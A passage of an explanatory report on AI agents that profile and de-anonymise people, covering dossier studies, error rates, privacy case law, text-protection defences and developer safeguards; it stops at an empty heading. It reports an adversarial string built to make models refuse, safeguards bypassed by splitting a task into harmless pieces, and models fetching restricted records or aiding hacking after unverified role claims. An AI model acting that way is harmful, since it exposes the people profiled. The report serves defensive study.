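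An observer can recover the concepts in a question without learning a secret about the user. One test question asks how indefinite leave to remain differs from British citizenship. An observer who learns that the topic is immigration law and citizenship might suspect that the user is an immigrant, but the user could be a law student.

The researchers gave the observer its biggest advantage through where they placed the links. They first ran the agents on these tasks to see which pages the agents opened early, then added the link to 2,600 of those pages in a stored copy of the web. A real observer would have to control, or be able to alter, pages that a stranger's agent happens to visit. The profile test also requires that the observer can tell which visits come from the same user's agent.

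Four existing defences for agents lowered the F1 scores by no more than three percentage points. They check for malicious instructions, sensitive data being sent out or actions that don't serve the user's task, so they don't flag an agent for opening a relevant reference. Liang and colleagues propose that the agent download everything a page links to, whatever the question, and choose privately which copies to use. This cut the F1 score for Stack Exchange questions from 89% to 39%, but required more than four times as many page downloads. The observer still recovered 91% of the true concepts, but about seven in ten of the concepts in the reconstruction were wrong.

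## Agents that compile a profile from public sources

The earlier methods mostly start from one kind of record, such as encrypted traffic, forum posts or a location trail, and infer a fact or a name from it. An agent that already has the name can instead search for everything published about that person, from school newsletters and company registers to a cousin's wedding photographs, check the pieces against each other and write up the result. Investigators have long done this by hand and call it open-source intelligence (OSINT), but it took so many hours that few people were investigated this way.

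### From a name to a profile

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the facts such an agent can find by how much inference they need. A page may state a fact, such as an email address, or only imply one, as the invented post about the school blazer implies Glasgow. Other facts appear on no page, and an agent can get them only by combining sources that are harmless separately. The researchers asked 60 people how invasive each kind of fact would feel coming from a stranger, and the ratings rose with the amount of inference and combination. The participants disagreed about whether looking into public information invades privacy at all, with answers from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion".

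Often someone else published the facts an agent collects about a person. Universities, employers and clubs have good reasons to post lists of staff and prize winners, and little incentive to take them down.

Chen and colleagues' agent starts with a person's full name and main affiliation and works in rounds. In each round it gathers pages, discards those that seem to be about someone else, and updates a list of facts, replacing outdated entries and deleting any that newer evidence contradicts. It then looks for gaps in the list and tries to fill them in the next round. The result is a profile with supporting sources. Errors matter most when the agent decides whether a page is about the right person, because later rounds build on whatever it has accepted.

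The researchers tested the agent on 30 consenting first authors of papers at a computer science conference and checked every fact by hand. Human experts investigated the same people.

| Who searched | Facts per person | Share correct | Wrong facts per person | Time per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | about 7 | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | about 21 | 14 minutes |
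| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | about 5 | 5 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 0 | 18 minutes |

The paper's abstract reports over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for less than $3, but only the GPT-4o version was both that accurate and that fast. The humans found far fewer facts and got none wrong, so they worked differently, not just less effectively. Chen and colleagues chose academics as a worst case because academics have unusually tidy public records. They checked only the facts the agent reported, so the check doesn't measure how much the agent missed.

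### The mass-profiling study

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a dossier on a named person, and asked the people profiled to judge their dossiers. These people could check the results, whereas nobody could confirm the matches for the redacted interview transcripts.

According to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, the project went through an ethics review and the volunteers gave informed consent. The agent compiled dossiers on about 140 of them. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs, and cost about $100 each. Eighty-nine volunteers read theirs in full and answered a questionnaire. The researchers have not released the agent.

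The agent started with a name and enough detail to tell the person apart from namesakes. It used only sources that anyone can query online. Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, an article for a Russian security news site, lists social networks, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search data from past leaks. These sources can therefore contain details that people didn't choose to make public, such as those leaked from a shop they once used.

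The agent found home addresses, travel histories and anonymous accounts. One volunteer was sure that their address appeared nowhere online. The agent worked out that two of another volunteer's relationships had overlapped, and the volunteer confirmed an affair they thought they had hidden well. Other dossiers mentioned a little-known family tie to a senior military officer, a relative in a psychiatric institution, and a father's disappearance years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends didn't know about. Several of these facts are as much about relatives or former partners as about the volunteer, and a volunteer cannot consent for them.

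### What the volunteers thought

The volunteers rated the accuracy of their dossiers 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% found at least one item that stood out, and the median volunteer found 11. Of the two news articles, Antipov's describes these items as facts the volunteers thought extremely hard to find, while 爱范儿's describes them as findings that shocked the volunteers. A fact can be hard to find without being alarming, so the volunteers' answers about harm are a better guide to the danger. About 24 volunteers (27%) thought the information could seriously harm them or people close to them.

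The volunteers estimated that a person would need a median of 30 hours to produce something comparable, and about 12% doubted that a professional could do it at all. At the $72 an hour that investigators in the same study charged on average, 30 hours would cost $2,160, or roughly 22 times the price of a dossier. The 30-hour figure is a guess by people who had probably never done the work, and they may have overestimated how long the easy parts take a professional who knows where to look.

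The volunteers also chose to take part, which could bias the results in either direction. Someone hiding from a violent partner is unlikely to let researchers investigate them, so 27% may understate how many people a dossier could seriously harm. But people who sign up for a study of AI profiling may spend more of their lives online than most, and an agent would find less about someone who doesn't. About 50 people who received dossiers are missing from the ratings, and they may have found the result too dull or too upsetting to finish.

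### The comparison with private investigators

Paleka and colleagues hired three professional investigators to measure the cost of the same work directly. The investigators and the agent tried to answer 88 questions, fixed in advance, about seven volunteers' families, romantic relationships, where they lived and other personal details. The investigators could use their normal tools, paid databases and AI services.

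| | Average cost of an investigation | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigators, after about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, smaller budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The headline claim that the agent is 18 times cheaper comes from dividing $284 by $16. The $284 is almost four hours at $72 an hour, so it seems to cover only the investigators' time. The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could.

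The 88 questions cover only seven people, so they are a smaller sample than they seem. If one of the seven has hardly any online presence, nobody will be able to answer most of the dozen or so questions about that person. Even if the questions were independent, the margin of error on 55% would be about ten percentage points either way, so the agent and the investigators could have tied despite a noticeable difference in ability. The 23-point lead at the larger budget is less likely to be due to chance, but seven people are too few to estimate how large the lead would be among people in general.

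The rules also favoured the agent. The investigators had to work online, and Antipov notes that they could not interview witnesses or visit places. A five-minute phone call to a former neighbour might settle a question that no web page answers. They also had only about four hours, and nobody tested how much better they would have scored with the 30 hours that the volunteers thought necessary. The comparison supports only the claim that, for research done entirely at a desk, the agent matched a professional's half day of work for the price of a meal.

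Nobody would have hired a private investigator to profile most people, so for them the alternative to an agent's dossier was no dossier. At $100 each, an organisation could use agents to compile dossiers on 10,000 people for about $1 million. Investigators spending 30 hours on each person would charge more than $21 million and need 300,000 hours, or around 150 years of full-time work for one person.

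### Errors in the dossiers

About 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossier. This is compatible with an accuracy rating of 8.2, because a document that long contains many claims that could be wrong. When the researchers checked the material on 20 volunteers in detail, they found that about 3% of the claims were false and could not determine whether another 2% were true. Of the false claims they assessed for harm, 13% could have done serious damage.

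A rough calculation shows what these rates mean for one person. Suppose that a 12,800-word dossier makes 400 separate claims. Then

false claims = 400 × 0.03 = 12

seriously harmful false claims = 12 × 0.13 ≈ 1.6

The typical dossier would then contain one or two false statements that could do serious damage. The real number depends on how many claims a dossier makes and whether errors are spread evenly, which they probably aren't.

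Some mistakes were comic, as when the agent took a family cat's Facebook account to be the volunteer's sister. Another dossier wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their professional achievements, a charge the volunteer said could end a career. An employer who ordered the dossier could not have known that this claim was among the 3% that were false.

The average probably also hides large differences between kinds of fact. A dossier contains many easy claims, such as where someone went to university, and a few difficult ones, such as whether two relationships overlapped. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy separately for 17 categories of personal information. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 93% of the time overall but 59% of the time in the worst category, where GPT-4.1 was right 21% of the time. Finding that a few easy facts are correct is therefore little evidence that the rest are.

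True details also make false ones more believable. *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026) is an interview study of doxxing, the hostile publication of someone's personal information, on Chinese social media. In one case, attackers put a man's face into pornographic videos and posted them beside his real identity. The fakes did damage because viewers could connect them to a real person. Some participants had also seen old posts resurface, which they didn't regard as doxxing in itself. They said the harm came when attackers combined the posts with newly exposed contact or identity details. A dossier puts this material in one place, along with any errors.

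### How courts treat compiled facts

Paleka and colleagues argue that, without legal limits, AI gives governments and others unprecedented power over people's privacy and speech. American and European courts have accepted that compiling facts about a person can intrude on their privacy even when each fact is available somewhere. But these rulings bind particular holders of information, not a private person running an agent.

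The phrase "practical obscurity" comes from *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A journalist had requested, under the Freedom of Information Act, the FBI's criminal record on a man whose company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Many of the entries in such a record are public in some courthouse, but the US Supreme Court let the FBI refuse. It saw a vast difference between records that someone might find by searching courthouses across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". The ruling concerns what the government must hand over, so it doesn't stop anyone from visiting the courthouses or using an agent to search their websites.

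The CJEU applied similar reasoning to a private company in *Google Spain v AEPD and Mario Costeja González* (2014). A search for Costeja's name brought up two newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of his property to pay social security debts. The court reasoned that a list of search results lets anyone assemble "a more or less detailed profile" of a person from facts that would otherwise be very hard to connect. It held that Google had to consider requests to remove results from searches for a person's name when the information was inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, even if the newspaper had published it lawfully and could keep it online. The public's interest in the information can outweigh the request, for instance when the person has a role in public life.

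That description fits a profiling agent better than it fits a page of links. But the remedy requires a known company to write to. A person who doesn't know that someone has compiled a dossier on them cannot ask for its removal. Delisting also leaves the original page online, and an agent may reach it by another route.

The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution restricts searches by the government. Under the mosaic theory, a third line of reasoning in American courts, many observations can together count as a search even though no single one would. In 2010 a federal appeals court applied the theory to police who had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks, because a month of journeys reveals things that following him once would not. The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012) on the narrower ground that the police had physically attached a device to the car.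 Five justices wrote or joined separate opinions suggesting that long-term tracking would itself intrude on privacy.

The theory raises the question of how much data is too much, which the Supreme Court addressed in its June 2026 decision in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had made Google identify phones near the scene, and received about two hours of location data on Okello Chatrie. The government argued that this was far less than the days or months of records the court had protected in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the five justices behind the main opinion answered that even two hours can reveal deeply private activities, and that "[w]here the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies". A sixth, Neil Gorsuch, also ruled for Chatrie, but because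 he considered location records to be among the "papers and effects" that the amendment protects. The court left open whether the warrant was valid. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling as covering even short-term surveillance of people's movements.

The decision gives phone location data more protection from the police without relying on the mosaic theory. It also weakens the rule that people lose constitutional protection for information they give to a company. It doesn't settle what happens when the police collect public posts, registers and photographs, since they then demand nothing from a third party. The natural argument that compiling a 12,800-word dossier from such sources is a search would rely on the mosaic theory, which the Supreme Court has not yet adopted for public web pages. The Fourth Amendment wouldn't restrict an employer,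 a stalker or a data broker.

### Legitimate investigation

Much valuable work consists of compiling public facts about named people. After a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, the investigative group Bellingcat used photographs and videos that soldiers and bystanders had posted online to trace the launcher to a Russian army brigade. The Dutch-led criminal investigation later reached the same conclusion. To identify the brigade's members, Bellingcat went through soldiers' social media accounts one at a time, which is profiling. This differed from doxxing in its purpose and the seriousness of the suspected crime, and because Bellingcat published its reasoning under its own name, so that others could challenge it.

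Civil society groups also track far-right activists online. *Ctrl-F-Resist* (2026), an interview study of such groups, treats their exposure as a serious danger. The researchers concealed the identities of the organisations and interviewees because publishing details of the groups' methods and weaknesses could help the movements they watch. An agent that helps a small organisation track extremists would help extremists identify its staff just as well.

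Investigators who use a commercial model also reveal their targets to the company that provides it. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies and found that researchers disagree about this. Some consider it too risky to send sensitive police or intelligence work through an outside provider, and favour models that run on the agency's own computers.

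The main problem the survey identifies is a lack of evidence. More than twenty of its 74 studies raise concerns about hallucination, where a model fluently states false things. Only one measured how often a complete open-source investigation system hallucinated, and it reported 4% under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce. The 3% from the 20 dossiers is therefore one of very few such measurements. Many studies examine collecting and analysing information, but few examine verification.

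Good results on a written test are also weak evidence that a model can do an analyst's job. Palmieri and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4o answered 91% of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, while human experts averaged 72%. In another test, which copied the real work of analysts who sort incoming material, research it and write reports, no model produced acceptable work on the hardest tasks. They recommend that models gather and sort material while people remain responsible for checking it and deciding what to do.

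Journalists ordinarily check their claims, and libel law gives publishers a further reason to do so. If a person spent two minutes on each of 400 claims, checking one dossier would take more than 13 hours and cost about $960 at the investigators' rate, nearly ten times what the agent cost. Someone investigating one suspect can afford that, but someone profiling 10,000 people almost certainly won't pay it for each of them, so mistakes are least likely to be corrected in the largest collections of dossiers.

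## Protecting text before it is shared

An agent can only compile information that somebody has released. People can edit a post before publishing it, and a hospital can edit its records before giving them to researchers. Editing the text doesn't remove the metadata released with it. For example, Paleka and colleagues' agent sometimes inferred a programmer's time zone from the times when the programmer changed shared code.

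### Why removing names is not enough

The invented post about the school blazer doesn't name a person or a town, so a tool that deletes names and places would leave it unchanged. The remaining clues still point to a Glasgow parent with a child starting school and at least one older child. Suppose that 6,000 people fit that description, and that each further clue is true of one in ten of those who remain. After k more clues,

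people left = 6,000 / 10ᵏ

Four clues leave an expected 0.6 people, so the writer is probably the only match. Real clues overlap, since a nurse is more likely than other people to mention night shifts, so identifying someone would usually take more than four. But a person with a few hundred posts has given far more than that, which is why Lermen and colleagues could still match many Hacker News accounts to people after removing the direct identifiers.

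Names and email addresses are easy to delete because each one identifies somebody by itself. Other details, like the birth dates and postcodes in Sweeney's tables, identify someone only in combination. In free text, almost any detail can be part of such a combination, so no one can list them all in advance.

### Deleting what a rule can find

The simplest tools look for patterns, such as the format of a phone number, and check words against lists of names. Many also use a small model trained to recognise people, places and organisations. They delete or mask whatever they find. In the Reddit study described earlier, GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55% accuracy after a commercial tool of this kind had processed the text, down from 86%.

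Damage to the text is harder to measure, and many studies leave it out. *Morpheus* (2026), an evaluation of software that removes identifying details from Greek medical text, points out that a program can score 100% by deleting the whole document. The study therefore also checked clinical facts that should have been kept, and found that the software had altered 2.8% of them. An earlier study cited in *Morpheus* found similar damage, with 0.81% of the clinical information overlapping exactly with removed text and another 1.78% overlapping partly.

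When Morpheus mistakes a medical term for a name, it replaces the term with a person's name. The reader loses the term but never sees one drug in place of another.

### Rewriting that tests itself

Staab and colleagues later proposed using the attack to test drafts. One model guesses the writer's attributes from a draft and explains which passages led to each guess. Another model rewrites those passages, and the cycle repeats.

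For the blazer post, the rewriting model might change "the messages" to "the shopping", "subway" to "train" and "primary one" to "school". The result would still be a readable story about walking home in the rain, with little to show which country it happened in. The post would lose almost nothing if the writer only wanted to grumble, but it would be useless if she wanted other parents to tell her where to buy the blazer. Those parents would need the detail that revealed the city, and no rewriting method can both hide that detail and keep it for them.

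*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (February 2026) describes a more precise version called TRACE. It uses both the inferring model's explanation and its attention, the numerical weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. TRACE takes the last layer's weights just before the model answers, adds them up for each word and marks the highest-scoring words for rewriting. The researchers report that it made inferences by commercial models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro substantially less accurate, and did better than earlier rewriting methods.

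A writer can test a post only against today's models. If it stays online for twenty years, stronger models may infer more from it.

Rewriting also cannot reduce a model's accuracy below that of guessing. A model that has to choose between male and female will be right about half the time even if the text contains no clues, and someone profiling thousands of people still gets an answer for each of them.

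### Small additions that disrupt inference

The second part of the method in *Stop Tracking Me!* is meant to stop the model from answering. It adds a short string to the end of the post, chosen so that a model asked for the writer's personal details will begin its reply with "I" and then a word of refusal, as in "I cannot answer that". A search program changes parts of the string at random and keeps the changes that raise the score

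J(s) = log p(first token is "I") + β · log p(second token signals refusal, given "I")

where s is the string, p is the probability the model assigns, and β sets how much the second token counts. The search needs only one or two tokens of output per attempt, so it is cheap, but it does need to see the model's probabilities. That is simple with a model whose weights anyone can download and often impossible with a commercial one.

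Some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, tended to answer even after starting to refuse. The researchers used a different string for these models, which steers them to a chosen wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman.

On open models, rewriting and the added string together cut the accuracy of attribute inference from around 50% to below 5%, the largest drop reported for any defence here. Guessing would score higher than that, so the drop must come mainly from refusals and induced errors. The string doesn't change the words of the post, so a human reader, or a model that the string doesn't affect, can still use any clue that survived the rewriting.

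The researchers report that a string made for one model often works on other models and with differently worded questions. But the attacker chooses the model, possibly years after the post is published, and the models tested, among them Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, are already old. The string doesn't change the post's meaning, though readers would see some odd text at the end. The wrong inferences it causes can also harm the writer.

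### Paraphrasing to hide style

Paraphrasing to hide authorship changes a text's wording but keeps its facts, unlike rewriting to hide attributes, which changes the facts. Desai and colleagues tested paraphrasing as a defence against models that name an author from a single text. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, instructing it to make the style less identifiable while keeping the content and meaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the author of each version, and the researchers averaged the results.

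| Texts | Model naming the author | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Signed journal reviews | Both | 20.8–23.5% | 14.8–15.2% |
| Reviews lent by six researchers | Both | 40.7–41.2% | 14.9–15.6% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly two-thirds of the correct answers for the lent reviews but only about a third for Reddit comments and journal reviews. It helped least with short stories and research papers, probably because their content can identify the author and a good paraphrase preserves it. Similarly, a reviewer who recommends his own articles still recommends them after a chatbot has changed every sentence. The instruction to keep the meaning therefore limits both the damage to the text and the protection.

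After paraphrasing, the models could still name familiar authors more easily than others, so the writers who most need this defence benefit least from it. The tests also didn't include Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the study.

A journal or forum that bans AI-written text might also reject a contribution that a model has paraphrased, and its readers might assume that the writer had nothing to say. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the prose, Fable 5.2 detected the AI's part in 81% of cases, even though some of the edits were very light.

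### Planted false facts

Another approach is to leave the true facts in place and add false ones. According to 爱范儿, the researchers in the December 2026 profiling study tried this with one volunteer, planting small, reversible falsehoods where other people were unlikely to notice them. They thanked a nonexistent girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, gave a different birth year and home town on a social media profile, and slightly changed the dates of an internship on LinkedIn.

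The agent compared its sources and wrote in the finished dossier that the person was engaged in deliberate, mild obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect. Checking that detail used about 5% more of the agent's budget, or about $5 at the average price of a dossier.

One volunteer is not much evidence, but the result is what one would expect when a few new falsehoods are added to years of consistent records. It counts against flyingpenguin's claim that a few false details would ruin such methods. It doesn't show whether decoys would protect pseudonymous accounts, because the agent already had this volunteer's name and could compare each decoy with other pages about him. If an account has given a false city and profession since its first post, the agent might have nothing to compare them with, but nobody has published a test of that.

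Decoys also create problems for the person who plants them. The dossier showed that the volunteer had something to hide, which might interest an employer or a jealous partner more than his birth year. False employment dates can cause trouble with people who have a legitimate reason to check them.

### Pseudonymised hospital letters

The results so far suggest that editing gives partial protection at best, but Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *The Text Beside the Image*, a large study of German hospital letters. They studied pseudonymisation, which replaces identifying details with stand-ins. In a post for general readers with the same title, Maier (2026) wrote that with enough detectors "pseudonymising clinical free text has become very safe".

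The researchers used 15 programs that look for identifying details, including a set of hand-written rules and eight language models. They recommend combining 13 of these and replacing anything that at least one flags. This produces two kinds of release. One replaces each name with the same realistic false name every time it occurs, and the other uses a label such as "PERSON". They tested both on 400 cardiology discharge letters, English court judgments, news and other texts in three languages, and emails from Enron.

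In one test, an open language model, gpt-oss-120B, tried to identify which of ten candidates a replaced name referred to. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Texts | Names found | Other words altered | Right person picked, false names | Right person picked, labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German discharge letters | 99.98% | 13% | 8.5% | 12.0% |
| English court judgments | 99.58% | 15% | 11.0% | 34.0% |
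| News and other texts | 93.52% | 7% | 29.0% | 63.0% |
| Enron emails | 99.06% | 38% | Not reported | Not reported |

In the discharge letters, the detectors missed one of 2,800 mentions of people. An attack that matched the frequency of the false names to a public list of common names identified nobody. Another attack, which was trained on labelled examples and compared the words around each name, ranked the right patient first in about one of 138 queries (0.71%), no better than chance.

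Missed names mattered much more than the choice of replacement. When Maier and colleagues replaced names in the emails only if two detectors agreed, the share of names found fell from 99% to 83%. Names left unreplaced rose from 152 to 1,816, and the word-comparison attack succeeded about five times as often.

To catch nearly everything, the software also altered 13% of the non-identifying words in the letters. With a similar union of all 15 detectors, the score of a program that extracts medications dropped by about 0.02, but it had scored only 0.37 on the original letters, so it was a poor test for damage. A program that sorts passages into sections scored 0.75 on the originals and lost 0.07 when false names replaced the detected text and 0.04 when labels did. A hospital could accept those losses for many kinds of research, though a researcher studying rare side effects might not.

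### How both findings can be true

The clinical study mainly tested whether a name could be recovered after software had replaced it. The studies of forum posts tested whether someone could identify a person from the rest of the text, which can be possible even in a document that passes the first test.

Discharge letters are also unusually hard to link. Doctors write them in standard phrases, so the style isn't the patient's. In this collection, 56.2% of people appear in only one letter, which leaves nothing to link it to. Even before any replacement, the word-comparison attack found the right patient only 2.73% of the time, compared with 72% for the Enron emails. Maier and colleagues accept that the near-zero figures are due more to the letters than to the protection. The names in the test weren't real either, because the letters had already been de-identified and the researchers inserted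 new names.

Replacing names with labels protected people less well in the court judgments, which are public, than in the German letters, which are not. The software found 99.58% of the names in the judgments, a slightly smaller share than in the letters. With labels in place of the names, the language model still picked the right person 34% of the time in the judgments, but did no better than chance on the letters. The researchers think the model memorized the judgments during training and can use them to identify the people involved. False names seemed to prevent this by giving the model a conflicting name, but anyone who knows the scheme can turn them back into labels.

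The attacks were also weaker than those that worked on forum accounts. None used an agent with web access, and the word-comparison attack relied on similar vocabulary. In the Hacker News test, an older method found almost nobody, while one built on language models found about half. A low score against simple attacks is therefore weak evidence about stronger ones.

The study deliberately left dates in place. They made up 84.7% of the identifying words in the letters, and the researchers call them an obvious way to re-identify someone. A neighbour who knows the day an ambulance came could narrow a hospital's letters to a handful. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) describes the usual remedy of shifting all of a patient's dates by the same number of days. This preserves the intervals that doctors need, such as the time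 between an operation and a complication, but someone who already knows those intervals could still use them to identify the patient.

Apart from people's names and dates, other identifying details survived more often. Some remained in 9.5% of the letters, affecting 13.3% of the patients.

So "very safe" is fair for the narrow case where a hospital gives a small group short, formulaic letters about people who appear once and whose illnesses aren't public knowledge. It doesn't extend to a psychiatrist's notes of what a patient said, let alone the patient's own posts.

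### The legal test for anonymous data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to anonymous data. A company may sell such data, publish it or train models on it without needing a legal basis under the GDPR or having to answer requests from the people it came from. Pseudonymised data normally remains personal data, so all the GDPR's duties still apply.

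Under recital 26 of the GDPR, data is anonymous if nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used, taking account of cost, time, and current and developing technology. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about internet addresses, the Court of Justice held that a means isn't reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

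Under this test, anonymous text can become personal data as inference gets cheaper, even if the text itself doesn't change. An investigator's 30 hours might well have counted as disproportionate effort. It is much harder to say that of an agent that costs a few dollars per attempt, at least when the text is as detailed as a long forum history. A dataset released ten years ago could in principle have been anonymous then and no longer be anonymous now, and its publisher cannot recall the copies.

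In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the court had to decide whose means of identifying people count. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on its decisions. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and kept the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte might receive their data. The SRB replied that the comments weren't personal data for Deloitte.

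The court decided three points.

- An opinion is by its nature closely linked to the person who holds it, so a comment relates to its author without any further analysis.
- Pseudonymised data isn't personal data for everyone in every case. If a recipient has no reasonable means of identifying the people, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
- The duty to inform people depends on the position of whoever collects the data, at the time of collection. The SRB held the key, so it should have told them, whatever Deloitte could do.

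The dispute was about the codes, not about whether a comment's wording could identify its writer. A recipient with a strong language model now has a means of identification that nobody needed to consider when Deloitte received the files. If a shareholder writes a financial column, the comment alone might be enough to identify them. The ruling is more reassuring for a hospital that shares letters with one research team under contract than for one that posts them online, where any reader with an AI agent is a recipient.

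In November 2025, two months after the judgment, the European Commission proposed writing a version of the second point into the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. The Commission could also set criteria for when pseudonymised data stops being personal for certain organisations.

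The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, opposed the new definition in February 2026, arguing that it goes further than the court did and would narrow the meaning of personal data. A compromise draft that circulated among the member states' governments that month reportedly dropped the new definition. The change can take effect only if the European Parliament and the governments agree on a text. Until then, the existing definition applies as the court interpreted it.

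## What model developers can do

Editing can't protect a post that others have already copied, but model developers can still intervene because requests to profile someone often pass through their systems. Several already pad their streamed answers, which hides the length of each piece from eavesdroppers. They can also change what a model will do for its users, what it learns in training and what it remembers.

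| Measure | What it can interrupt | Cost to legitimate users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usage rules | Nothing directly, but they give the company grounds to act | Vague rules may deter lawful research |
| Trained refusals | The inference, if the request reveals its purpose | Journalists and people checking their own exposure get no answer |
| Monitoring and bans | Later requests from the same account | Staff or software read private conversations, and some bans are mistakes |
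| Limits on search tools | Collecting facts and matching accounts | It becomes harder to trace a relative or check a landlord |
| Removing names from training data | Recalling a name from a writing style | The model knows less about who wrote what |
| Testing before release | Nothing directly, but it shows which other measures a model needs | Releases may take longer |
| Limits on memory | Combining facts from separate conversations | Users have to repeat themselves |

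### Usage rules

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 banned gathering, monitoring or profiling people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 forbade collecting private information, such as health data or unpublished contact details, without permission. Google's policy of December 2024 forbade tracking people without their consent, but allowed exceptions where the public benefit outweighed the harm. According to Antipov, Meta's terms forbid using its AI services to conduct surveillance or violate privacy.

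Most of this wording concerns private information, such as unpublished phone numbers, but a profiling agent works mainly with public information and may build a dossier without collecting any private facts. OpenAI's wording comes closest to covering this, because it mentions profiling and sensitive information. But a rule only affects someone who ignores it if the company refuses the request or closes the account.

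### Trained refusals

Developers can train a model to decline certain requests. In Desai and colleagues' authorship tests, published in December 2026, the two Claude models refused most often, but on fewer than 2% of the texts. Most of those refusals concerned journal reviews, many of them signed. Claude Fable 5.2 gave an answer for all but 14 of the 1,258 pseudonymous Reddit comments.

Fable 5.2 also answered "anonymous" for 151 texts, usually because it found too little evidence to name anyone. Only 50 of its 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person.

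Fable 5.2 gave the 14 refusals when used through Anthropic's API. When the researchers sent the same comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it gave no answer on 323 of them, or 26%. The instructions and checks around the model probably explain most of this difference. Anthropic could therefore make refusals much more common without retraining the model, but it would also have to stop the model from refusing ordinary questions about who wrote a poem.

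In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) tested a wider range of requests on ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of 55 requests in plain language. About 44% of the 55 replies mentioned law, policy or ethics, and about 45% suggested a less intrusive alternative. In one case, ChatGPT explained how to classify the politics of large numbers of people from their writing, then declined to supply a program to do it.

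Hussain chose the requests to show what ChatGPT could produce, so 60% is not an estimate of how often it helps people who want to spy on others. Some requests were for disinformation, and others, such as planning cameras for a public area, could be ordinary work for a town's engineers. ChatGPT was least helpful with automated surveillance workflows, giving guidance on two of seven. Each request ran only once, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which version of the model the website uses.

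Refusing in words is also not enough when a model can use tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) describes a stress test in which one model set a condition for looking up a client's financial profile, then requested the sensitive details without checking that the user had met that condition. In another, Google's open model Gemma 3 agreed to fetch a complete restricted patient record because the user claimed to be a senior doctor. A hospital's database can check whether a doctor has permission to see a record, so that check belongs in the database rather than in the model's judgement.

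### Different people, same request

A request to an assistant for everything public about a named woman could come from a former partner she has fled, a reporter checking whether she lied about her career while running for office, or the woman herself. All three might use the same words. Training a model to refuse such requests will fail the reporter and the woman, but if it is trained to help, it will also help the former partner.

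A model can ask users for a reason, but it can't tell whether the answer is true. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) found that weaker models helped with hacking tasks as soon as the user was described as a security researcher. Claude Opus 4.5 asked for documents proving authorisation only after it had helped. The study calls this trend worrying because such documents are easy to forge.

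A company could verify the identity of people who want to check their own exposure, perhaps by sending a code to their phone. Users would have to give the company more personal data, and an abusive partner who can unlock the phone would pass the check. Verification wouldn't help the reporter, who can't rely on the candidate's consent.

Harmful investigations can also consist of harmless questions. Someone might ask when a gym's Tuesday class ends, which schools are near a certain park, and whether a photograph shows a particular street. Many people ask questions like these for ordinary reasons. The steps in Lermen and colleagues' matching method also resemble office work, since they are summarising text, comparing summaries and judging which match is best. Li, who matched redacted interviews to published papers, reported that dividing the job into harmless-looking tasks could get past existing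 safeguards.

A partial solution is for the assistant to decide whether to answer based on what the answer contains instead of who is asking. It could discuss a politician's public record but decline to give anyone's current home address, daily routine or likely illness. This would protect the woman from her former partner without depending on his honesty. It would also prevent her from seeing exactly what he could find, and hinder a reporter who needs to identify a soldier from photographs.

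### Monitoring and banning accounts

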